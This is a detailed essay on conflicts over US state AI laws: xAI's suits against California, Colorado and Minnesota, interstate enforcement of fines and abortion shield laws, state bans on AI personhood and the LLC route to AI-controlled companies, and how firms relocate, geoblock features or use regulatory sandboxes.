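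On March 5, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The judge criticised xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). PPC Land reports that the judge accepted xAI was entitled to sue but found its trade-secrets claim too abstract, because the company had to show that the information it would disclose qualified as secret. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* lists briefs due into July 2026. No decision appears to have followed by early December, so California can still enforce the law. The Justice Department had not intervened in this case by late April, when it intervened in the Colorado one.

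The Colorado complaint, filed on April 9, 2026, was broader. It made six claims, under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. News From The States reported that xAI said Colorado's original act imposed "onerous, nationwide requirements". This is close to the a16z argument.

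On April 24, the Justice Department joined the suit, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI regulations, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department had already created a task force to challenge such laws. It made its own equal protection claim, alleging that the act compelled developers to discriminate by protected characteristics and also permitted them to discriminate to promote diversity, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. That claim would apply equally to a business operating only in Denver.

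On April 27, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI act. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's own attorney general had jointly asked the court to suspend deadlines because the legislature might replace the act. The order was therefore less of a defeat for Colorado than NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026) suggested. In May, the legislature replaced the act with SB 26-189, which dropped the duty of care that xAI and the department had challenged. No ruling on any of their claims has been reported, and xAI would have to bring new claims against SB 26-189 to get a decision on the new law.

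xAI challenged Minnesota's nudification ban only on free speech grounds, arguing that it is an overbroad, content-based restriction on speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* reports that at an August hearing, xAI's lawyer objected that the state would punish the company "for allowing a user to nudify themselves". The state replied that terms of service forbidding such images were not enough while users could still make them.

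The Justice Department played a smaller part in the Minnesota case than in Colorado. It filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's views without making it a party. The department argued that Minnesota's ban goes further than federal law, which requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, and warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back the industry. It did not ask the judge to block the ban.

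Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification, mainly because of xAI's timing. The governor had signed the ban in May, but xAI sued on July 27 and asked for emergency relief two days later, with the law due to take effect on August 1. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes Frank's reasoning that a company that really feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. The September 4 ruling did not consider whether xAI was likely to win on free speech. Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026) reports that Frank also declined to suspend the ban during an appeal.

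The Eighth Circuit suspended Minnesota's nudification law on October 2, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. The suspension appears to have still been in force in early December. The same court had blocked Minnesota's drug-price law, but the two orders are unrelated because xAI made no Commerce Clause claim.

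xAI had good reason to prefer free speech. A court that strikes down a law on that ground normally casts doubt on similar laws in every state, and Congress cannot rescue them. A Commerce Clause victory gives a company less. The state might keep the rule for users within its borders, and the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to authorise state laws that would otherwise violate the dormant doctrine, as it did for insurance in *Prudential v. Benjamin* (1946).

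The courts in xAI's suits have not decided whether the difficulty of dividing training by state counts as an excessive burden, or whether a frontier law can reach a developer with no users in the state. The drug-price appeal pending in the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, could clarify part of the law first. A ruling there on out-of-state sales would bind federal trial courts hearing any challenge to Illinois's audit requirement.

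## Must one state honour another's AI penalties, or a legal status created there for an AI?

A state can have full constitutional power to regulate a developer and still need another state's help to enforce its law. California might ask a Texas court to collect a fine from a company whose property is all in Texas, or to apply a California statute. Texas must normally honour a final California judgment but can often decline to apply a California statute. A company run entirely by software might ask Idaho to accept the legal status it received in Wyoming. Whether Idaho can refuse depends mostly on Idaho's statutes and on whether a court elsewhere has already ruled for the company.

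### When a judgment crosses the border

In *Baker v. General Motors* (1998), the Supreme Court recognised limits on a state's duty to honour another state's judgments, but refused to create a public-policy exception for final judgments. Ronald Elwell, a former General Motors engineer, had settled a dispute with the company in Michigan, and the Michigan court's order barred him from testifying against it. A family suing General Motors in Missouri over a fatal car fire wanted him to testify. The Court allowed this because Michigan could not control a Missouri case brought by people who had taken no part in the Michigan one.

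An AI company that owes damages to an injured user cannot escape by keeping its money in a lenient state, but states need not enforce each other's penal judgments, such as fines owed to a government. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), a company director had signed a false statement that the company's capital was fully paid. New York law made him personally liable for the company's debts, and a creditor won a judgment against him there. Maryland's courts refused to enforce the judgment because they considered it a penalty. The Supreme Court reversed, because the money compensated a creditor harmed by the director's conduct. It held that a judgment is penal in this sense if its purpose is to punish an offence against the public.

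### Could California collect a fine in Texas?

Suppose a frontier developer has its offices, computers and bank accounts in Texas and takes in more than $500 million a year. It fails to report the theft of a model's weights, and a California court orders it to pay $1 million under SB 53. California's attorney general then asks a Texas court to collect the money.

Texas could probably refuse to enforce the fine. Only the attorney general can seek it, its size depends on how serious the violation was, and none of it compensates a victim. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), the Supreme Court declined to help Wisconsin collect similar penalties from a Louisiana insurer that had not filed reports with Wisconsin's insurance commissioner. In *City of Oakland v. Desert Outdoor Advertising* (2011), Nevada's highest court likewise refused to enforce a California judgment that penalised a billboard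 company for breaking Oakland's rules on signs.

California's best reply comes from *Milwaukee County v. M.E. White* (1935), in which the Supreme Court required states to honour each other's tax judgments. The attorney general could argue that a civil fine is a regulatory tool, more like a tax than a criminal sentence. I think this reply is weak for SB 53 because its fines exist to punish and deter.

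The case for making other states collect is stronger for New York's charge on large developers, which funds its new AI office and works much like a tax. If a developer did not pay and New York won a judgment for the money, Texas would probably have to collect it.

Texas can choose to enforce a California fine, and it has some reason to cooperate. Its own AI act carries fines of up to $200,000, and it may need California's help to collect them because many of the companies that might owe them keep their property there.

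The question will rarely arise, because a developer with customers in California nearly always has money there. Apple and Google, both based in the state, collect subscription payments for many chatbot apps and pass most of the money on to the developers. A California court could order them to pay the state instead, and could also seize what business customers owe the developer. The penal exception matters more for a company that has stopped selling in California, or for the operator of a small nudification site with no American bank account. Even then, a victim who wins damages can take that judgment to any state where the operator has property.

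### How abortion shield laws work

States have more freedom to withhold help when another state relies only on a statute. They use this freedom most fully in abortion shield laws, which protect doctors and others from punishment by states that ban abortion. According to the Associated Press's *3 GOP states go to US Supreme Court* (2026), thirteen states ban abortion at all stages of pregnancy, and eight have laws meant to protect providers who prescribe abortion pills to patients in those states.

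A shield law typically bars the state's own officials from cooperating. Police do not arrest the doctor for another state, courts do not enforce its subpoenas, and the medical board does not punish the doctor for the prescription. The governor can also usually refuse extradition, because Article IV of the Constitution requires states to return only people who have fled from justice, which does not cover a doctor who was never in Louisiana.

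The main test has been the case of Margaret Carpenter, a doctor in New Paltz, New York. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued her in December 2024 for allegedly prescribing abortion pills to a patient in Texas, as Ms. Magazine's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton Foiled in Scheme* (2025) recounts. She did not appear in court. In February 2025 a Texas judge ordered her to pay about $113,000, including legal fees, and to stop prescribing the pills to Texans, according to The Nightly's *Texas abortion case rejected as New York clerk refuses to file judgment*. New York's governor has separately refused to extradite her to Louisiana.

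New York lets creditors file most out-of-state judgments directly with a county clerk, but not judgments won by default, so Texas submitted papers to start a new court case on its judgment. In March 2025, Taylor Bruck, the acting clerk of Ulster County, refused to file them, and Paxton sued him in July. Justice David Gandin dismissed the suit on October 31. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judge Rejects Texas’ Efforts to Collect Abortion Pill Fine* (2025) quotes his finding that Carpenter's services fell "squarely within the definition" of what the shield law protects. Hoodline's *Texas Appeals As Ulster Clerk Stands Firm In Abortion Judgment Showdown* (2026), an AI-assisted local news story, reports that Texas appealed in May 2026. No ruling on the appeal has been reported.

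New York may have had a good constitutional defence even without its shield law. Texas's government brought the case, and most of the money appears to be a penalty, so New York could invoke *Huntington*. The clerk's refusal would be much harder to defend if a patient had won damages for an injury. In *Kenney v. Supreme Lodge* (1920), Illinois courts refused to hear a suit to enforce an Alabama judgment over a man's death, because an Illinois statute barred suits about deaths outside the state. The Supreme Court held that a state cannot avoid its duty to honour another state's judgment by barring its courts from hearing suits to enforce it.

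Texas might try to get around the penal exception by letting private people sue, as it did in S.B. 8. This might not work, because the test in *Huntington* is whether the money compensates someone the defendant injured, and a stranger who collects a reward for suing has not been injured.

A broader challenge is now before the U.S. Supreme Court. On September 30, 2026, Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama asked it to hear a suit against New York, Massachusetts and California over their shield laws. Their *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint* calls the dispute "one of the most serious interstate aggressions in our Nation's history". The Court can hear disputes between states directly but rarely does. Mary Ziegler, a historian of abortion law, told the Associated Press that the states bringing the suit would have a stronger case if they had first asked the highest court of one of the states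 they want to sue to order its officials to cooperate.

California, Massachusetts and New York's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) makes the related argument that other courts can review the laws. It also disputes that the challenged provisions caused the plaintiffs' alleged injuries. The brief is dated November 30, and the Court appears not to have decided by early December whether to take the case.

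### Could a state shield AI companies in the same way?

A state that wanted to attract AI companies could copy much of a shield law, but the copy would protect them less than the original protects doctors.

| What the state's officials would refuse to do | Does the Constitution require them to do it? | Value to an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Extradite an employee who was never in the other state | Generally no | Small, because the main AI laws impose civil penalties |
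| Enforce another state's subpoenas for documents and witnesses | Generally no | Possibly large, if the records and engineers are in the shield state |
| Collect a fine owed to another state | Probably not | Small, because a court could often refuse anyway |
| Collect damages owed to an injured person | Yes, if the first court had jurisdiction | None, because the refusal would be unconstitutional |
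| Apply another state's AI statute in a local lawsuit | Usually not | Some, but claimants could sue elsewhere |

A state could obstruct another state's investigation most by refusing to enforce its subpoenas. If California's attorney general suspects that a Texas developer has misdescribed its safety tests, the proof may be in the developer's internal messages. Nearly every state has adopted a uniform act that makes it easy to obtain evidence for a lawsuit in another state, but each state's legislature can change its version. If Texas stopped cooperating, California could ask its own courts to penalise a developer that withheld the documents, provided they had jurisdiction over it.

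A shield law that targeted one state could also be unconstitutional. In *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2016), a Nevada court had ordered California's tax agency to pay an inventor about $1 million, although Nevada limited awards against its own agencies to $50,000. The Supreme Court held that California must get the same limit, because Nevada's special rule showed hostility to another state's laws. A Texas statute that required judges to reject claims under California's AI laws but allowed identical claims under Texas law might fail for the same reason.

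The larger difference is that Carpenter can practise in New York without entering Texas or keeping money there, while an AI company can ignore California's courts only if it can do without California's customers. A shield law would therefore be more useful to someone who gives away a model's weights than to a company selling subscriptions.

Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, requires any government restriction on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Act protects a Montana data centre from Montana's own officials, but it is not a shield law, because it does not direct those officials to refuse help to other states. Montana also has no power to limit what California does to a company selling there.

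A Montana developer could still cite the act in a Montana court as evidence of the state's public policy and ask the judge not to apply a stricter California statute. That argument would not work against a final California judgment for damages. It might have some force if California asked a Montana court to enforce an order to switch off a model, because the Montana court would itself be restricting the use of computers.

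### Which states deny that an AI can be a person?

A legal person can own property, make contracts and sue. Companies are legal persons although they are not human. No American court has given an AI this status, and several legislatures have acted to prevent it.

Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, with AI as a secondary target. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces it to farmers' and legislators' worries that activists would win rights for animals and natural resources. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, also warned of a Texas brothel that had planned to give its robots workers' rights. The statute denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's 2024 law is broader in one respect, because it forbids government bodies from recognising AI personhood as well as from granting it.

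Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislature removed the ban on AI personhood from its 2023 bill before passing it. The remaining text is a general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes. Lists of states with a ban often include North Dakota anyway, such as those in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

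Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, clarifies that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. As a rule for reading statutes, it is also narrower than Utah's ban. Some of the sponsors' reasons came from real events. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites robots appointed as chief executives and a candidate in Wyoming who tried to run an AI system for public office.

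Other bills have not got as far. Oklahoma's bill passed the House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review, but then stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). Ohio's HB 469 would declare that no AI has consciousness, but *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass any AI rules before its December deadline. In September a Kentucky legislator announced another bill, which would also stop people from using an AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). No fifth state appears to have enacted such a law by early December.

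Supporters mainly fear that companies will blame their software. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that if an AI is not a person, "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". The law professor Michael Froomkin agreed that people who build a program might escape responsibility if it became a person, but he thought other questions about AI liability were more urgent.

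AI Frontiers argues, to the contrary, that an AI agent that could own property would have something to lose, so courts might be able to deter it from breaking the law. On this view, a ban rules out that deterrent before anyone knows whether it would work. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws or bills expires or requires legislators to review it as the science changes. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law as a violation of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June.

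### Can an AI use a company as its legal shell?

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American company law already offers software much of what personhood would. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible kind of business whose owners are called members:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, which requires the company to do whatever the AI decides.
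3. The founder transfers money and the AI software to the company.
4. The founder resigns, leaving the company with no members.

The AI has no rights of its own, but it controls a company that can still own property, sign contracts and go to court.

The last step is the weakest, because many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for ninety days. Bayern suggested forming two companies, each the other's only member. The lawyer Matthew Scherer doubted that courts would read the statutes to allow this, since legislators wrote them for businesses with human owners. A founder can avoid the problem by remaining a member on paper and promising not to interfere, but a court might then hold the founder responsible for what the company does.

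In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument but thought the result dangerous. He warned that states could hardly stop it, because they compete for company charters, as Delaware does, and a company can easily move its charter to a more permissive state.

### Must a state with a ban accept the company?

Suppose Wyoming charters an LLC that an AI controls, and the company sells accounting services to customers in Idaho. The Idaho ban does not clearly apply, because the company claims legal status for itself, not for the AI. The statute also expressly does not revoke the status of any company or "other legal or business entity" that Idaho recognised before July 2022. A court would probably read this as protecting the types of business that Idaho law already allowed, including LLCs, although a literal reading might protect only companies that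 existed by then.

Tennessee's and Utah's laws leave the same gap. Both states even have statutes for decentralised autonomous organisations, businesses in which software can carry out much of the management. AI Frontiers likewise notes that the personhood bans do not address whether non-persons can run companies. Some newer bills, in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin, would bar AIs from holding corporate office. But even if Ohio passed its bill, Wyoming law would normally still govern who can manage a Wyoming company, under the internal affairs doctrine.

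The Constitution also gives the company some protection. A state may require outside companies to register before doing local business, but it cannot use that power to block interstate trade. In *Allenberg Cotton v. Pittman* (1974), Mississippi's courts refused to enforce a Tennessee company's contract with a local farmer because the company was not registered there. The Supreme Court held that the refusal violated the Commerce Clause. Idaho would have a better defence if it refused to recognise any company without a human member, wherever it was formed, because that rule would not favour local businesses.

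The company's position would be strongest if it had already won in court. If a Wyoming court with jurisdiction over an Idaho customer ordered the customer to pay the company's bill, Idaho would have to enforce the judgment, even if its own courts would have dismissed the case.

A ban on AI personhood does little to stop developers from escaping liability, which is what its supporters fear most. A developer can put a risky AI service into a separate company with few assets, so an injured customer may find nothing to collect. Courts can sometimes hold the owners liable when a company is a sham, but that remedy depends on company law, which personhood bans do not change.

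### Would a state have to recognise a marriage to an AI?

Some bills go further than the general personhood laws by specifically banning AI marriage. Wisconsin's AB 959 would have done so, and the Ohio and Missouri bills contain similar provisions. No jurisdiction permits AI marriage, as an essay in AI Frontiers observes, so these bans would matter only if a state began to allow it. The essay suggests that a narrower law could ban these marriages and refuse to recognise any performed elsewhere.

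If Nevada licensed marriages between humans and AIs, other states could easily refuse to recognise them, because the place-of-celebration rule is a courtesy with a public-policy exception. The Respect for Marriage Act would not help the couple. It covers marriages between two individuals, which courts would almost certainly read as two human beings, and it does not forbid states from refusing recognition because one spouse is software.

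A Nevada judgment declaring the marriage valid probably would not help much either, because Idaho would not have taken part in the case, just as North Carolina had taken no part in the Nevada divorces it refused to accept. And if the AI was not a legal person, it could not be a party to the case.

A trust is a more practical way to provide for an AI companion after one's own death. Many states allow trusts that have a noncharitable purpose and no particular beneficiary, usually for up to 21 years. A human trustee could own the money and spend it on keeping the AI running. Because the trustee would be the legal owner, a state could honour the trust without treating the AI as a spouse or a person.

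## Do AI companies move, withdraw from states, or follow the strictest rule everywhere?

Most state AI laws apply to any company with customers in the state, so a company usually cannot escape them by moving its offices. It can sell one product nationwide that meets the strictest state's rule, make a separate version for that state, or stop selling there. Companies have often switched off a feature in a strict state. Few are known to have moved because of an AI law, and it is hard to tell how many have adopted one state's rule everywhere.

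### A simple model of the choice

An example with invented figures shows how the choice can depend on a company's size. Suppose a state with 4 percent of a company's customers requires chatbots to check every user's age. The check reduces sales by 1 percent wherever the company uses it. A large developer sells $5 billion a year in the United States, and a start-up sells $5 million. Each dollar of lost sales counts as a dollar of cost.

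| Choice | What it costs | Large developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national product | Building the check, plus 1 percent of all sales | $10m + $50m = $60m | $300,000 + $50,000 = $350,000 |
| A separate version for the state | Building the check, running two versions, plus 1 percent of sales in the state | $10m + $15m + $2m = $27m | $300,000 + $200,000 + $2,000 = $502,000 |
| Leaving the state | All sales in the state | $200m | $200,000 |

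The large developer makes a separate version. The start-up leaves, because building the check would cost more than it earns in the state.

Small changes can reverse both answers. If the check drove away less than about 0.3 percent of sales, the large developer would use it everywhere, because running two versions would cost more than the sales lost in other states. The start-up would also use the check everywhere if several states adopted the same rule and together accounted for more than 7 percent of its sales, because leaving those states would then cost more than the $350,000 national product.

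The risk of lawsuits makes leaving a state more attractive, because a company that stays might misread the law or build a faulty compliance check. Even a rich company may therefore switch off a single feature that earns it little there.

The model leaves out companies that ignore the law, relabel the product or try to change the rule. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their main products. If they succeed, they avoid all three costs in the table.

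### Moving to another state

The best-known relocation of AI work happened in December 2016, when Uber moved self-driving cars from San Francisco to Arizona. Uber had begun carrying passengers in the cars that month without the permit California required for testing, arguing that it did not need one because a person sat at the wheel and monitored the car. The state revoked the registrations of sixteen cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, which required no special permit and where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them.

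Uber moved only its self-driving car tests out of California. Its headquarters stayed in San Francisco, and within three months it had obtained a California permit. It could move the tests easily because the permit requirement depended on where the cars drove, and test cars do not need Californian passengers.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Governor Doug Ducey suspended the tests, and Uber closed its Arizona programme two months later. Federal investigators put most of the blame on the inattentive safety driver and Uber's poor safety practices, but they also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. Arizona's light rules had brought the state jobs and publicity, along with risk to its residents.

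Self-driving cars provide the closest parallels. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where it lacked the permits for a driverless service, it used human drivers. Tesla already had its headquarters in Austin, though, so regulation was probably only one reason for starting there.

Evidence that AI laws have driven headquarters out of a state is much weaker. The data company Palantir moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026, while Colorado's original AI act was still due to take effect, but it gave no reason in its announcement. The move would not have freed it from the act if it kept doing business in Colorado.

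AI companies have threatened to leave states, or been rumoured to be leaving, more often than they have left. During the debate over SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California while the state's attorney general examined the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave, and it stayed. California then passed SB 53, and no frontier developer appears to have left because of it.

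### Switching off a feature in one state

The clearest evidence that companies treat states differently comes from face recognition. Companies have to consider an Illinois law requiring consent to face scans, which Facebook's users sued under. Texas has a similar law, which lets the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation.

In late 2025 Google confirmed that Ask Photos, which lets people search and edit their pictures by describing what they want, was unavailable in Texas and Illinois. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* reports that Google did not say why. The feature relies on "face grouping", which uses face recognition to collect pictures of the same person. 9to5Google points out that the photographer may have agreed to Google's terms while the people in the pictures have not. A company cannot easily get consent from everyone who appears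 in its users' photos, so it might be impossible to build a version that complies with the strictest reading of the two states' laws.

Google blocked the Ask Photos feature in Texas and Illinois but kept the rest of Google Photos there, and similar editing remained available in its Gemini app, according to DIYPhotography's *Google Pixel 10 Ask Photos Feature Blocked in Texas and Illinois*. Google was probably more cautious because it had agreed in 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion, partly over its collection of biometric data.

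Several makers of home cameras have also withheld facial recognition in some places. Ring's *Familiar Faces*, a help page for a feature that names the person at the door, lists Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon, as places where the feature is unavailable "due to specific legislation". Ring is unusual in giving the law as its reason. Honeywell Home's *Where is Facial Recognition not available?* listed Illinois as early as 2022. A customer in Texas described a similar block on Wyze cameras in *Friendly Faces*, a thread on the company's forum.

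A company may withdraw even a feature that it thinks the law does not cover. In May 2022 Meta switched off face filters and avatars in Illinois and Texas while insisting that they did not use face recognition. It said it wanted to avoid "meritless and distracting litigation".

Texas's light AI act therefore attracts some AI companies, while its older biometric law leads companies to withdraw some AI features from the state. Someone who looked only at which states have strict AI statutes would not have predicted these withdrawals.

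### Therapy chatbots and pornography sites

Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000. The therapy app Ash immediately blocked new users there. Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, reports that Ash told those users to email their legislators, so the block also served as lobbying.

Earkick, another small company with a similar app, instead stayed in Illinois because it found the law unclear. Around the same time, it stopped calling its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" and started calling it a "chatbot for self care", which cost far less than building a new product would have.

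Quartz (2026) reports that six states have handled AI therapy in four different ways, so a chatbot can satisfy Utah's disclosure rules and still provide therapy illegally in Illinois. This gives companies a strong reason to block or change the service state by state. But even where specialised apps withdraw, patients can still have therapy-like conversations with ChatGPT, as a law professor notes in the Institute of Government and Public Affairs' *Q&A with Sara Gerke*. Some people in Illinois may therefore have switched from a therapy app to a general-purpose chatbot.

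Pornography sites provide better evidence of where users go. From 2023, Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, blocked its sites in more than a dozen states that required proof of age. It had first tried to comply in Louisiana, where it said its traffic fell by about 80 percent. In terms of the model, offering a separate version for these states would have lost Aylo nearly as many customers as leaving them, and it would also have had to pay for age checks and risk lawsuits.

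David Lang and colleagues found in a 2025 paper that Google searches for Pornhub fell by 51 percent in states that adopted these laws. Searches for a large rival that did not check ages rose by 48 percent, and searches for virtual private networks rose by 24 percent. The pattern suggests that a law can drive users from companies that comply to companies that don't, although the study measured searches rather than visits.

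### Following one state's rule everywhere

Critics of state AI laws often predict that the strictest state will govern the whole country. Thierer (2025), of the R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that companies nationally "will be forced to comply with the most aggressive regulatory baseline". Google and Ring blocked their photo features only in particular places, which is direct evidence that this does not always happen.

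The safety frameworks that frontier developers published under SB 53 are weak evidence that companies follow the strictest rule everywhere. Anthropic, for example, published one in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. But a document on a public website is available in every state, so publishing one is little indication of what a company would do if it could comply in California alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published voluntary safety policies by mid-2024, so SB 53 made part of an existing practice mandatory.

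Better evidence would be developers changing how they test or release models everywhere because of SB 53, in ways burdensome enough that they would otherwise have avoided them. Outsiders can rarely identify such changes, because a company that adds a safety test does not usually say which law or concern prompted it.

Character.AI's decision about minors is also hard to attribute to state law. In November 2025 the company barred users under eighteen from open-ended conversations with its chatbots nationwide. California had just passed SB 243, its companion chatbot law, but it did not require such a ban, and bereaved families were already suing the company. Lawsuits can arise in any state, so they give a company a reason to change its product across the country even if only a few legislatures have acted.

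A clearer test begins on January 1, 2027, when New York bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" behaviour by companion chatbots towards children. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that penalties could include shutting down the chatbot. If companies remove the banned behaviour only for children in New York, the law will not have changed how their chatbots treat children in other states.

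Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and asked the court for a temporary order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Scribner (2026) notes in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* that OpenAI could change ChatGPT nationwide or use location checks to change it only for Floridians. Location checks could keep Florida's minors off the service, but the restriction on developing new models would affect users in every state.

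### Do waivers attract companies?

Some states try to attract AI companies by suspending their own rules, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. Utah's waivers last one to three years. The best-known recipient is Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines at $4 each. State laws normally allow only licensed professionals to renew prescriptions.

Doctronic chose Utah partly because of the state's rules. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that Utah had the "most mature AI sandbox". The waiver contract, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), requires Doctronic to register to do business in the state but not to relocate there, and leaves it to obtain any other permits it needs. Utah cannot waive federal law, and the Food and Drug Administration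 has not authorised any AI chatbot.

Utah's waiver also does not allow Doctronic to renew prescriptions for patients outside the state. The service checks that patients are physically in Utah, according to IT Brief UK. Nevada divorces were different, because a New Yorker could get one in Nevada and have it recognized at home.

The pilot is small. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports, using data that journalists obtained from the state, that there were 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. At $4 each, all 2,317 requests would have brought in less than $10,000. The pilot is probably valuable to Doctronic for the data, the publicity and the chance to persuade other states.

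Its evidence of safety is also limited. In the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription, and at least one of two reviewers agreed in 97 percent of cases. But those physicians worked for Doctronic. In thirteen of the renewals reviewed through September, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. The state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to check the results.

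In a letter dated April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a progress report by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy written about three months after the launch, says that the state knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits".

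Other companies have followed Doctronic into the sandbox. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI. These include first prescriptions for acne, according to *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026). The pilots support the prediction that permissive states gain business, though the gain is only a few trials.

Other states have been slower to follow Utah than Doctronic hoped. In January a co-founder expected "a dozen other states" to approve something similar in 2026, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Utah becomes first state to allow AI prescription refills* (2026). In November the company was still planning its expansion. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services,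 many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. If those bills pass, organised advocacy may have contributed as much as competition between states.

Texas's AI act created a sandbox in which companies can test products for up to 36 months without some of the usual licences. Little is public about which companies have joined, so it is hard to say whether the sandbox has drawn any to the state.

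### What does the patchwork cost?

Most claims that the patchwork of state laws is expensive include no cost estimate. The International Center for Law & Economics says the burdens are "rapidly multiplying" but does not measure them. Its warning about Texas concerns an early draft modelled on European law, and the act that Texas passed is much less demanding.

Thierer cites two estimates by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. Rinehart had language models read AI bills and estimate the hours needed to comply. The estimates for an early version of New York's RAISE Act ranged from roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $110,000 to $280,000, or less than 0.1 percent of revenue for any company above the final act's $500 million threshold. The method is quick and easy to repeat, but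 nobody can know how accurate it is until companies report what they spent.

The largest cost estimates concern privacy law. In 2022 ITIF, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated that fifty state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. It assumed that every state would pass its own law and extrapolated from the costs of existing ones. The estimate is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because a company that has built a system for answering privacy requests from Californians can reuse much of it for requests from Coloradans.

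Government estimates also vary widely. California's privacy agency first estimated the direct cost of its rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and security audits at about $3.5 billion in the first year. It later narrowed the rules and cut the estimate by roughly two-thirds. Both figures cover only California's rules, so they do not show how much differences between states add to companies' costs.

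Anyone arguing about a patchwork of state laws has to establish that extra cost, because a company would still have to pay for audits and notices under a single national law with the same duties. None of these estimates compares the cost of many different laws with the cost of one law that protects people equally well.

### Are small companies hit harder?

Differing state laws probably burden small companies more than large ones, because small companies have fewer customers over whom to spread their legal fees. The frontier laws exempt small companies from most requirements, but laws on therapy, hiring and companion chatbots can still cover them.

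The best measurements come from studies of the GDPR, the European privacy law that took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared around that time and that launches of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users. The GDPR applied throughout the European Union, so this is evidence that regulation can discourage small developers even without a patchwork of different laws.

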